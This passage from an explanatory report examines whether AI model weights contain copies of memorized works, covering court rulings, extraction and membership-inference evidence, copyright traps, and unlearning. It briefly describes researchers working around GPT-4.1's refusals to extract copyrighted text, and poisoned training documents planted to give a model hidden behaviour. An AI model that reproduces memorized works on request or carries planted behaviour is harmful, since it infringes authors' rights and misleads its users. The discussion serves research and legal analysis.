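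The two courts had very different evidence. In Munich, GEMA could name the songs and show outputs that reproduced them. In London, the claim about outputs was no longer part of the case by the time of judgment, and Getty had not proved that any of its photographs were in the weights. Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* quotes the judge's holding that a model "which does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy. That holding leaves open whether a model that does reproduce them would be one, so both rulings could be right on their own facts.

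The Munich and English courts may still disagree about what it means to store a work. The Munich court held that fixing a work in the form of probabilities is enough. An English court could decide that weights altered by a work never "store" it in the required sense, however much of the work the model can reproduce. If the owner of *Harry Potter* sued in London over Llama 3.1 70B, the evidence would be better, and the court could not easily avoid the question by finding that nothing was in the weights.

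### The EU Court of Justice

The German law on reproduction implements an EU directive, so the EU Court of Justice could settle the question for the whole EU. The court's first generative AI case is *Like Company v. Google*, in which a Hungarian web publisher is suing over Google's Gemini chatbot. But the case probably won't settle whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work it has memorized.

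In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the court on 3 November 2026, in a non-binding opinion, not to answer the questions about training. The publisher had no proof that Google trained Gemini on its articles. The publisher's right also covers only "online use" of a press publication, and training is not such a use, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The questions Szpunar considers answerable are about articles that Gemini retrieves from the web in real time, which a chatbot can reproduce without having memorized anything.

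Szpunar provisionally considers that training involves reproducing works, but that the text and data mining exception usually permits this if the developer had lawful access (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). This is in tension with a remark in the Suno judgment that the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works at all if developers can't prevent memorization. The case Szpunar advised on was still under deliberation in late November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

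### What it means to recover a work

The claim that someone can recover the work from the weights is hard to assess because, in a loose sense, it is always true. A short program that prints every possible text, one after another, will eventually print every novel, including those nobody has written yet. A language model that samples without restrictions could also produce any text, since it gives every token at least a tiny probability. If being able to produce a book were enough to make a model a copy of it, every model would be a copy of every book.

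The program is not a copy of anything, because it does nothing to single out a real novel from the other texts. The user has to do that, and we can measure how much information it takes. Picking out a result that has probability p takes −log₂ p bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The table applies this formula to a passage of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, assuming a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

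| Source of the passage | Probability of the passage | Information the user must add |
|---|---|---|
| Program that prints every possible text | 1 in 32,000⁵⁰ | 748 bits |
| Model that has never seen the novel and gives each correct word a probability of one in four | 1 in 2 × 10²² | 74 bits |
| Model that produces the passage once in ten thousand samples | 0.01% | 13 bits |
| Model at the usual threshold for extraction | 0.1% | 10 bits |
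| Compressed file of the novel | 100% | 0 bits |

The drop from 748 bits to 74 comes from knowing English. Only the further drop, to 13 or 10, is evidence of memorization.

#### A compressed file

Nobody doubts that a zipped novel is a copy of the novel, even though the file is unreadable until software unpacks it. A copy can also lose detail, as an MP3 of a song does. File compression is the best analogy for a heavily memorized book.

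The comparison to a compressed file is weaker in other cases. Unpacking a file gives the same result every time, while a model usually draws its words at random. A zip file also holds only what someone put into it, while a model's weights are also used for millions of other purposes, and nobody can point to the ones that hold the novel. The Munich court thought this didn't matter. The JPEG comparison supports the court only up to a point, because a JPEG contains one picture.

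#### A video recorder

Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the analogy between a model and a video recorder, which can reproduce any film but contains none until someone feeds one in. If the analogy held, the user would be the one making the copy. They argue that a recorder reproduces all films equally well, while a model is much better at producing some texts than others. The Munich court also rejected the analogy. German law can treat the user of a recording service as the person who makes the copy, but the court held that Suno's users merely trigger an output whose content comes from Suno's model.

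Still, a model behaves like a recorder when it repeats text from the prompt, as OLMo 2 did in the repetition test. The same model can also store text in its weights, so a test has to separate repetition of the prompt from recall of stored text.

#### A prompt that supplies most of the work

If a tester gives a model the first 90 words of a 100-word poem and the model adds the last ten, the result is evidence about those ten words at most, and it may be poor evidence if the ending is easy to guess. The length of the prompt matters less than whether it contains the material allegedly copied. GEMA prompted Suno with whole song lyrics. That test would have been worthless in a suit over the lyrics, but GEMA claimed that Suno had copied the music, which the prompt did not contain.

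The sliding-window tests of books are harder to classify, because every prompt is real text from the book. The prompt identifies a passage but doesn't supply what comes next. A model that had never seen the book could do little with it, so the continuation must come from the weights. But someone who needs half the novel to get the other half is hardly reading the novel from the model. The test is therefore good evidence that the weights encode the work, but much weaker evidence that someone could perceive the work from them. The *Harry Potter* recitation avoids this problem.

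#### A passage that appears once in ten thousand samples

To produce a 50-token passage with a probability of even 0.01%, a model must give the correct tokens a typical probability of 83% each, so the passage is more present in the model than the 0.01% makes it seem. A tester would need 23,025 independent samples to be 90% sure of seeing the passage at least once.

If a whole book of 100,000 tokens consisted of 2,000 such passages, the chance of getting the book in one run of random sampling would be 1 in 10⁸⁰⁰⁰. Yet someone who owns the book could use a standard compression method called arithmetic coding to write a file of about 3.3 kilobytes that, together with the weights, reproduces it exactly. The file records corrections to the model's predictions. For the unfamiliar novel in the table, it would be over five times as large.

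The weights hold most of what is needed to rebuild the book, but nobody could ever obtain it by ordinary sampling. Someone who thinks of a copy as encoded information will probably say that the weights contain the book, while someone who thinks of it as something people can read from will probably disagree. The measurements can't settle this, because both sides can accept all of them.

### Lemley and Cooper's forecast

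Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will find that a model contains a copy of a work "only if it is straightforward to extract that work in outputs". They call this a functional approach because it depends on what the model does in practice, not on how it stores information. They argue that the statute and earlier cases give little help because copyright law has never had to decide whether information that might or might not produce a work is itself a copy of it.

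Lemley and Cooper present this as a forecast. They call the result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Cooper also wrote the earlier paper with Grimmelmann, and the two papers would lead to different answers in some cases. If only an expert with an unusual attack can recover a passage, the model contains a copy under the earlier paper's argument but probably doesn't under the functional test.

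Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in some of the cases the article discusses, including *Andersen v. Stability AI*, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. This work is a reason for caution about his forecast, though the forecast doesn't favor every developer. Under it, Llama 3.1 70B would probably count as a copy of *Harry Potter*, which would hurt Meta. The forecast is much more favorable to companies that keep their weights private and put strong safeguards around them.

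The outcomes in Munich fit the forecast so far. ChatGPT produced the lyrics when asked for them by title, and Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a statement that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were "often close to 100%". Suno is less clear. The court called the prompts simple, but 176 attempts is a lot for one song. The court's reasoning about special access would also cover works that are very hard to extract, so a later case could well reach a result that the functional test would not.

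American courts have not yet decided whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. According to Conventus Law, the Munich judges applied US law to the part of the Suno case about training in the United States, but left open whether the weights were further copies under that law.

### The tester's effort

The main problem with a functional test is that its result can change while the model's weights stay the same. ChatGPT seemed to have memorized almost nothing until researchers found the right prompt in the 2023 attack. GPT-4.1 also produced more of *Harry Potter* once researchers worked around its refusals. If they had stopped before that, a court might have found no copy, and a more persistent team could later have shown that there was one.

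The test also creates strange incentives. A plaintiff gains by spending more on attacks, and a developer gains by making its model hard to test. A company could remove the "copy" by improving its filter, without changing the model, and the copy would return if someone leaked the weights.

One reply is that the law can specify the tester in advance. A court could ask what a person with stated skills, access and money could extract, much as courts in patent cases ask what would be obvious to a person skilled in the field. The answer would then depend on the model and the standard, not on how hard a particular expert tried. Someone would still have to set the budget, but courts often draw lines like this, and any rule that includes the phrase "the aid of a machine" already depends on which machines people have.

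Another reply is to treat effort as evidence that a copy exists rather than as part of what a copy is. If every machine that could play a wax cylinder disappeared, the cylinder would still hold the song, but it would be harder to check. This view is close to the Munich court's position, and it fits the ChatGPT example well because the new prompt revealed what the weights already held.

But without any limit on effort, this position leads to odd results. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that nobody could obtain by sampling. Someone who owns the novel can only check that such a passage is more probable than it should be. It would be strange to say that people can "perceive" a text from an object that only lets them confirm a text they already have.

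The most defensible rule is probably somewhere in between. A court could ask whether a tester could recover the text with full access to the weights, a fixed computing budget and nothing from the book except its opening words. Filters and refusals would not affect the answer, since they aren't part of what the weights encode, but a passage that nobody could ever recover would not count. *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B passes this test easily, and *Sandman Slim* almost certainly fails it. The result for the passage that appears once in ten thousand samples depends on the budget and the search method. Random sampling would be slow, but beam search might find it much faster.

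This rule would be harder on companies with closed models than the functional test that Lemley and Cooper expect. A developer's filter could keep regurgitation near zero while the model's weights still contained a copy of a bestseller. The filter would help the developer argue that the model doesn't harm the book's market, but the copy could still expose the model itself to a court order.

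## Proving what a model was trained on

A developer can train a model on a novel without the model memorizing any of it. The weights then contain no copy, but the developer still copied the novel for training, and the copyright owner may want to sue over that copying. To do so, the owner has to show that the novel was in the training data, which outsiders usually can't see.

Extracting a text from a model can show that the model was trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough bound on the chance of a lucky match. Suppose a tester tries |P| prompts, and |U| different texts could plausibly follow them, all about equally likely if the model has never seen the real one. The chance that the model produces the real text by luck is then at most about |P| / |U|. Only one continuation of "1 2 3 4"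 is plausible, so a match proves nothing, but the opening of a news article has a vast number of plausible continuations. By the earlier estimate, a model matches 37 words of an unfamiliar novel about once in 2 × 10²² tries. Even with 5.3 million prompts, the number the authors' expert sent to OpenAI's models, the chance of a lucky match would be about one in 4 × 10¹⁵.

A long, distinctive match is very strong evidence that some copy of the text was in the training data, but it can't show which copy the model learned from. The bound is not a precise error rate, because real continuations aren't equally likely.

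Failure to extract a text from a model is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because training can leave traces too faint to extract. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) took the 1,000 texts that a statistical test marked most strongly as training data for a small model. Of these, 713 were training data, but even the easiest of the 713 to extract would take about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success.

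### Membership inference

The statistical test was a form of membership inference, which *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced as a privacy attack. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, where simply being included can be sensitive.

The tester computes a score for each text from the model's behaviour. The simplest method gives a higher score to texts on which the model has a lower loss, since training on a text tends to lower the model's loss on it. The tester then sets a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of training texts the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher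 than a random text the model wasn't trained on. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Loss is a poor score by itself because some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. Stronger tests compare the model with a reference model, which is similar but was not trained on the text.

Even a strong test can be wrong about most of the documents it flags. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), a test with a nearly ideal reference model flagged 3.8% of training documents at a false positive rate of 1%. The table applies those rates to 100,000 documents.

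| Documents in the training data | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.2%) | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50,000 (50%) | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

A flag multiplies by 3.8 the odds that a document was in the training data, so its value depends on the odds before the test. Those odds are already high if an author can show that the developer downloaded a pirate library containing her book. If she has no other evidence, a flag does little to help her.

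If 5% of documents are in the training data, 95% of the flags would be correct only if the test had a false positive rate of about 0.01% while still catching 3.8% of the training documents. A stricter threshold doesn't achieve this, because it also reduces how many training documents the test catches. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test catches only 0.19% of them, and the share of correct flags falls from 17% to 9%.

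### Tests that measured publication date

Early results for language models looked much better. To evaluate a test, researchers need texts from inside and outside the training data. Most developers don't publish their data, so researchers sorted texts by date. The WikiMIA benchmark treated Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 as training texts, and pages from 2023 onwards as texts from outside the training data.

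Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that a program can separate training texts from other texts in test sets such as WikiMIA without querying the model. On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date mentioned in a page fell before 2023 identified 52.3% of the training pages at a false positive rate of 5%. A classifier that only counted words identified 94.7%. The best published attack, which did query a model, had identified 43.2%.

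Blind methods, which guess whether a text was in the training data without consulting the model, beat the best published attacks for detecting training data on all eight benchmarks in one study. On a set of scientific papers, the blind method guessed that a paper was in the training data if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This caught 10.6% of the training papers with no false positives, while the best attack had caught 5.9% at a false positive rate of 1%. The attacks may still have detected some effect of training, but nobody could tell how much of their apparent success came from it.

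Books published after a model was trained work better as negative controls for extraction than for membership inference. In extraction, a memorized passage can be many orders of magnitude more probable than anything in the control book, so a modest difference in style hardly matters. Membership scores differ so little between seen and unseen texts that a change of topic can have a larger effect.

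### Thousands of reference models

The attacks may still have been too weak. Hayes and colleagues tested this possibility with LiRA, one of the strongest known methods. The tester trains many reference models on random halves of a collection, so each text is in the training data of about half the models. For each text, the tester fits one bell curve to the losses of the models trained on it and another to the losses of the rest. The score is how much better the target model's loss fits the first curve than the second.

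In one study, researchers trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models in each main attack. When the target model was trained with the usual single pass over the data, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. Going from 128 to 256 reference models improved AUC by only 0.2%. Repeating the training data had a larger effect. For one small model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

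Two papers add to the doubts about using LiRA as evidence. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that, for well-regularized models, LiRA's precision falls from near-perfect to much lower under realistic base rates. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank texts by risk. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that LiRA typically needs dozens of matched models to give reliable results, which is prohibitively expensive for large modern systems.

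Banaei and colleagues found a way to get a close reference model with less compute. The Allen Institute for AI had released OLMo 2 1B with its training data and the exact order in which that data was used. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training, but replaced about 0.2% of the training chunks with documents of their own. They had sorted the documents into 7,814 pairs, nearly all matched by source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random to insert. They used the institute's original model as the reference.

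The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one document from each pair inserted once. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. The average effect was 0.0221 nats per token, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable and a 50-token passage three times as probable. This average effect is detectable, but it makes no practical difference to a passage that would otherwise appear once in 2 × 10²² tries.

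The effect is much larger for repeated texts. For scientific papers inserted 32 times, it was 0.7258 nats per token, which compounds to a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁵ over 50 tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These rates are rough because each group had only about 100 pairs, but they suggest that membership inference works best on widely copied texts, which a tester can often extract anyway.

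#### One work or many

Evidence about a collection is much stronger than evidence about one document, because random variation averages out across documents. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Comparing the average scores of 20 training documents and 20 others raises AUC from 0.767 to 0.990.

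This seems promising for a newspaper with thousands of articles, but less so for someone who has written one novel. The newspaper would still need similar articles that it knows were not in the training data, and a reference model close to the one being tested. The number of pairs rises from 13 to 87 when the only reference is an earlier public checkpoint of OLMo.

### What the model would have done without the text

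Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference can't prove that a commercial model trained on a particular text. The relevant false positive rate is the chance that the model would have scored as high on the text if the developer had left it out of the training data. Measuring that rate requires retraining the model without the text, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do so.

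Suppose, to borrow an example, that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A tester compares the model's loss on the real book with its loss on a copy that uses the name Leo Osborne. The loss will probably be lower on the real book even if the developer removed every page of it from the training data, because Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites mention Harry Potter so often. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarize a novel is weak evidence that the novel was in its training data.

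Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect. Scientific papers that they never inserted into the training data still became more probable in their new model by 0.0421 nats per token, apparently because it had trained on other scientific papers. Inserting a paper a single time added only 0.0232 nats per token. A tester without matched papers for comparison could easily mistake training on the subject for training on the paper, and testing more papers wouldn't remove the error.

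Defendants could exploit weaknesses in membership inference tests, which try to determine whether a model was trained on a given text. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine a trial in which a developer discredits an investigator by showing that the test also flags similar examples the model was not trained on. A developer could also paraphrase texts before training on them. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on machine-paraphrased texts and then tested them with the originals. The tests became much less effective, though some signal remained in certain settings.

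The argument is strongest for closed models. Another official OLMo run, which used the same data in a different order, worked almost as well as the exact reference. A court could in principle order a developer to hand over the data needed to build a reference model, but the plaintiff could then search the data directly.

### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add fake streets to their maps to catch copiers. A writer or publisher can do something similar with training data, which solves the problem of the missing comparison.

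Zhang and colleagues suggest that a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article. More generally, the publisher draws one string at random from N possible strings and hides it in a page. Later, it computes the model's loss on all N and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the published string had no influence on the training data, it is no more likely than any other to rank among the lowest k. A test that requires it to rank there therefore has a false positive rate of at most k/N, which is 1% for 1,000 possible strings and k = 10. The test doesn't require retraining the model, because the publisher's random draw supplies the comparison.

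This limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee that a trap will work. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) hid synthetic passages in books used to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could not detect traps repeated 100 times per book. With 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, AUC reached 0.75, but that many repetitions add 100,000 tokens to a book, slightly more than the average length of the books. Novelists would not accept this in print, though a website could hide the text in its code or spread it over many pages.

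Developers may also remove the repetitions as duplicates, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) studies "fuzzy" traps, which vary the text from one insertion to the next.

Watermarks are less conspicuous than traps. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) make small edits that preserve a text's meaning but cause randomly chosen pairs of words to occur together more often. They then look for the same pattern in the model's output. They detected it at p < 0.01 even when the marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), data owners release a rewritten dataset that carries a mark tied to a private key. Both methods target fine-tuning, and one newspaper would make up a far smaller share of a model's main training data. Traps and watermarks also don't help current plaintiffs whose unmarked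 works developers have already collected.

### Searching the data itself

Discovery can remove the need to infer what a model was trained on. Ertan and colleagues point out that the fair use ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

PPC Land reports that the publishers' experts in the OpenAI news case count 6.3 million of the 10.8 million asserted works as training data, and that OpenAI argues there is no evidence of copying for the other 4.5 million. A membership inference test of all 10.8 million works, at the rates Banaei and colleagues found for OLMo, would correctly flag about 239,000, wrongly flag 45,000 and miss more than six million.

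A search also needs a threshold for what counts as a match, because web pages get truncated, edited and reprinted. PPC Land reports that The Times and the Daily News group seek judgment only on articles where at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. The publishers remove quoted material before comparing the texts. These rules make false matches unlikely but exclude some partial copies, which the publishers want a jury to consider.

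Records can also show where a developer got its training data and on what terms, which no test of a model could reveal. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that its filtered web data and some datasets it built itself included news articles. The publishers add in their brief that OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles under a licence for non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. A membership test could only suggest that a model had trained on these articles.

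A search only works on data that the developer has kept in searchable form. Whether OpenAI kept its chat logs that way is at issue in the pending sanctions motion. Anyone can search open training data without a court order. Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's data for overlaps of at least 40 words with the documents they planned to insert. They found overlaps for 156 documents that were supposed to be new to the model and replaced those documents.

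### Tracing an output to its source

A search of open training data can also start from a model's output and look for documents that contain the same passage. This works well for copied text, but most output doesn't match any document word for word. Attribution methods try to identify which training examples caused an output, even when it isn't a copy. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) describes current methods as lacking reliability and robustness, and proposes a better one for image generators.

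Even a better method may not be able to trace a generated image to its source. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, argue that many generated images have no single source. They ask how much an image would change if the developer had left out one training image, or everything by one artist, and kept everything else the same, including the random noise the generator starts from. They call an image unattributable if no such omission would noticeably change it.

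Retraining a model without each image in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers built generators out of separately trained components. With four components and each training image assigned to two of them, six images can each have a different pair. To remove an image, the researchers switch off the two components trained on it. Every other image has a different pair, so at least one of the remaining components was trained on it. The number of combinations grows very quickly as components are added. In principle, 20 components are enough for 184,756 images if each image is assigned to ten of them.

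Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and 162,770 images. The more images they used, the less the output changed when they left one out. One generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced an image whose closest match was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left the output largely unchanged, so an artist who had pointed to the resemblance would have been wrong about the cause. The pattern also held when they retrained 1,282 small models from scratch, and when they removed a fixed proportion of the data instead of one image.

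Dai and Gifford's result is convincing for the question they asked, but an output can have sources even if no single one was necessary. If the training data contains two near-identical photographs and either would be enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, even though the pair is responsible. They suspect that this kind of redundancy explains their findings. They also accept that large generators occasionally produce near-copies of training images, which can still be attributable.

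They suggest that a developer might be able to deny "access", one of the elements a plaintiff uses to establish copying, if an output can't be attributed to particular training images. This seems doubtful, because access normally means the defendant had an opportunity to copy the work, and a search of the training data can prove that regardless of which images influenced the output. Sag nevertheless cited the study in his brief in the OpenAI litigation.

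MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) calls it an open question whether the effect occurs in large language models. It quotes Grimmelmann, who expects attribution to fail "for interesting models" and expects that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

### Provenance as a safety question

Safety researchers also want to know what a model was trained on, though often for reasons other than copyright. Their concern closest to a copyright dispute is test contamination, in which a benchmark's questions end up in the training data and inflate the model's score. Because a benchmark contains many questions, researchers can combine the evidence from all of them. Its designers could write twice as many questions as they need, publish a random half and later compare the model's results on the two halves. The random split gives them a matched comparison, which newspapers usually lack.

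The Harry Potter problem also matters less here. If a model learns the answers to published questions from online discussions, it would be wrong to accuse the developer of training on the benchmark itself. But the score is still inflated, and a safety evaluator needs to know that. Paraphrased questions can inflate scores too, so a search for exact copies can't rule out contamination.

Poisoned documents, which an attacker plants to give a model a hidden behaviour, are harder for the developer to find. The developer already has the training data, so membership inference adds little. A text search helps only if the developer knows roughly what the attacker wrote. Removing documents one at a time could fail completely if the attacker planted 100 similar ones, because the other 99 would keep the behaviour in place. Removing the whole group would work, but someone must identify it first.

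A broad behaviour, such as flattering users, may come from thousands of documents, so it is probably more useful to ask which dataset or stage of training produced it. Dai and Gifford say their findings don't rule out attribution to groups of data. The OLMo experiment suggests testing this by repeating part of the training with one group replaced and comparing the two models. The test requires detailed records of what data the developer used and when. Copyright plaintiffs ask for some of the same records, though a court mainly needs to know whether particular works are in them.

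### Whether lawsuits made developers more secretive

Meeus and colleagues write that developers have become increasingly reluctant to disclose their training data, partly because of lawsuits. They say this as background and don't test it. Lawsuits do give developers a reason to withhold this information. PPC Land reports that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors in September 2025, and publishing a full list of sources makes it much easier for the next plaintiff to build a case.

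Developers kept training data secret even before the lawsuits. Das and colleagues include GPT-2, from 2019, among the models with undisclosed training sets, and the wave of generative AI suits began only in 2023. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep a good dataset from competitors. Some still release their training data despite the legal risk. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2's data while the lawsuits were under way, although a research institute has less to lose than a company with a billion users.

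Lawsuits have also made information public. Without them, the public might not know that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on books from Library Genesis, or that it obtained the research collection of Times articles. Much of the evidence remains redacted, so safety researchers often can't see what the parties learn. Litigation has probably made developers disclose less voluntarily and more under compulsion, but nobody seems to have measured either effect. A useful study would compare what developers published before and after being sued with what similar developers who weren't sued published over the same period.

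The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, even without a lawsuit. If the summary names the main datasets, a publisher could infer that its articles were probably included, which would raise the base rate for any membership test. But the summary couldn't show whether a particular article, benchmark question or poisoned document was in the data. Someone outside the company would need access to search the data itself to check that.

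## Unlearning: suppressing an output and removing what was learned

If a search shows that a developer trained a model on someone's novel, the author may want the developer to take it out again. Deleting the file from the dataset is easy, but the model has already learned from it, and nobody can pick one novel out of a set of weights. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its developer had never used certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers and policymakers also use the word for less demanding aims. Suppose that a chatbot recites a page of the novel. The developer could respond in three ways:

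- Block the output with a filter or a refusal. Users stop seeing the page, but the weights may still encode it.
- Make the page hard to extract, by training the model further until it gives the page a much lower probability.
- Produce a model that matches one trained without the novel. This is unlearning in the strict sense.

### The retraining standard

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the last aim, which has a formal definition. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, and R the rest. Because training involves randomness, training on R could produce many models, each with some probability. Unlearning is exact if applying it to a model trained on D gives the same probability distribution over models as training on R from scratch.

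Exact unlearning is rarely possible for large models, so most researchers accept an approximation. Call the result of unlearning U and the result of retraining V. One common definition requires that, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[V ∈ S] + δ

and that the same holds with U and V swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the two apart. The "results" can be the weights themselves or the outputs that users see, and this choice can matter a great deal.

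For example, suppose that unlearning cuts the probability of a 50-token passage from 0.5 to 0.001. A single attempt now misses the passage 99.9% of the time, but by the earlier sampling formula, 2,302 attempts have a 90% chance of producing it. A model that had never seen the novel would produce it about once in 2 × 10²² attempts. Unlearning has raised the information a user must add to pick out the passage from 1 bit to 10, which is about an eighth of the increase that retraining would achieve by raising it to about 74.

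An evaluator who compares single outputs and allows δ = 0.001 would pass the unlearned model on this passage. If the evaluator instead compares batches of 2,302 outputs, the model fails, because the passage appears in 90% of its batches and almost none of the retrained model's.

Researchers have tried to reduce the retraining needed to delete data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes an early method called SISA, which splits the training data into shards so that a deletion requires only partial retraining. The survey concludes that such methods generally fail at modern scale. They also don't work on a model whose developer didn't train it that way.

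### Removing data does not control outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. One is that suppressing an output doesn't remove the data's influence from the weights. Removing the data also doesn't guarantee that the output disappears. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, so its data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something very like him, because the data included photographs that people had taken and shared from places like Disney World.

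Two more mismatches arise because removing data from a model doesn't fully control what it outputs or what people do with those outputs. After a developer removes a patient's records, a user could still supply some facts about the patient in the prompt, and the model could infer the patient's health from what it learned about similar people. Someone can also use an otherwise harmless output to do harm. The last mismatch is collateral damage, since changing a model to remove one thing often changes how it handles others.

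The CommonCanvas example casts serious doubt on retraining as a complete remedy, because the developer has to decide what to leave out. Removing only the official pictures of Spiderman leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes in the training data, but removing everything related to comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would ruin the model for many other uses. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, and suggest that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts.

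### Which aim each request needs

A copyright order could require any of the three aims, depending on which copying the court finds unlawful. If the problem is infringing output, blocking it may be enough, although Bogen and colleagues note that no program can reliably decide when two works are "substantially similar" in the legal sense. If the court holds that the weights contain a copy, a filter doesn't remove it. Under the functional test that Lemley and Cooper predict, making the work hard to extract might be enough. It might not be under the Munich court's reasoning, which treats a work as copied even if people can perceive the copy only with special access to the model. Changing the model can't undo the copying that took place during training, so a court is more likely to award money for that.

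People also make privacy requests for different reasons. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine learning researchers often assume that this right covers trained models as well as datasets, but lawyers still dispute that. If a person objects that a company used her data without consent, blocking outputs doesn't address her objection, and the retraining standard fits best. If she mainly objects to strangers seeing the data, suppression could be enough. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice required Google to keep certain search results from users in EU countries without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

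A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It needs evidence that users can't obtain a dangerous capability by any means realistically available to them, whether or not the original data still influences the model. For a company's chatbot, blocking the output might be an adequate part of the argument. Users of an open-weight model can remove the filter and train the model further, so the developer would have to show that the capability doesn't return when they do. Matching a model retrained without the data isn't enough if that model is also dangerous.

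### Harry Potter, TOFU and MUSE

Some of the first examples of unlearning involved copyrighted work. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) reports that later analysis found residual traces of the books. Yoon and colleagues classify the method as knowledge editing because it trains the model to give different answers without removing the books' influence.

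TOFU, a 2024 benchmark, fine-tunes models on questions and answers about invented authors instead of using real books. A model can't have learned about these authors anywhere else, and it takes little compute to train a comparison model that never saw the forget set. TOFU's main score tests whether the unlearned model and the comparison model differ in how strongly they prefer correct answers to incorrect ones.

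The MUSE benchmark uses news articles and books, the same kinds of works as in the OpenAI litigation. It tests whether a model still reproduces the text verbatim, whether it still knows the facts, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. Only the last test compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the text. For the other two, MUSE measures word overlap with the correct text and counts a lower score as better. Yoon and colleagues object that a model that refuses every question would score close to zero, and could therefore be rated above a retrained model, which would still get some answers partly right.

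Many researchers have also used TOFU without its retrained model and checked only whether the old answers disappeared, which measures suppression. Another limitation is that TOFU adds the target knowledge by fine-tuning before removing it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that this gives researchers a controlled test but changes what the model originally knew. A few invented biographies from the last stage of training may well be easier to remove than a bestseller that the model saw in hundreds of places.

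### Asking more than once

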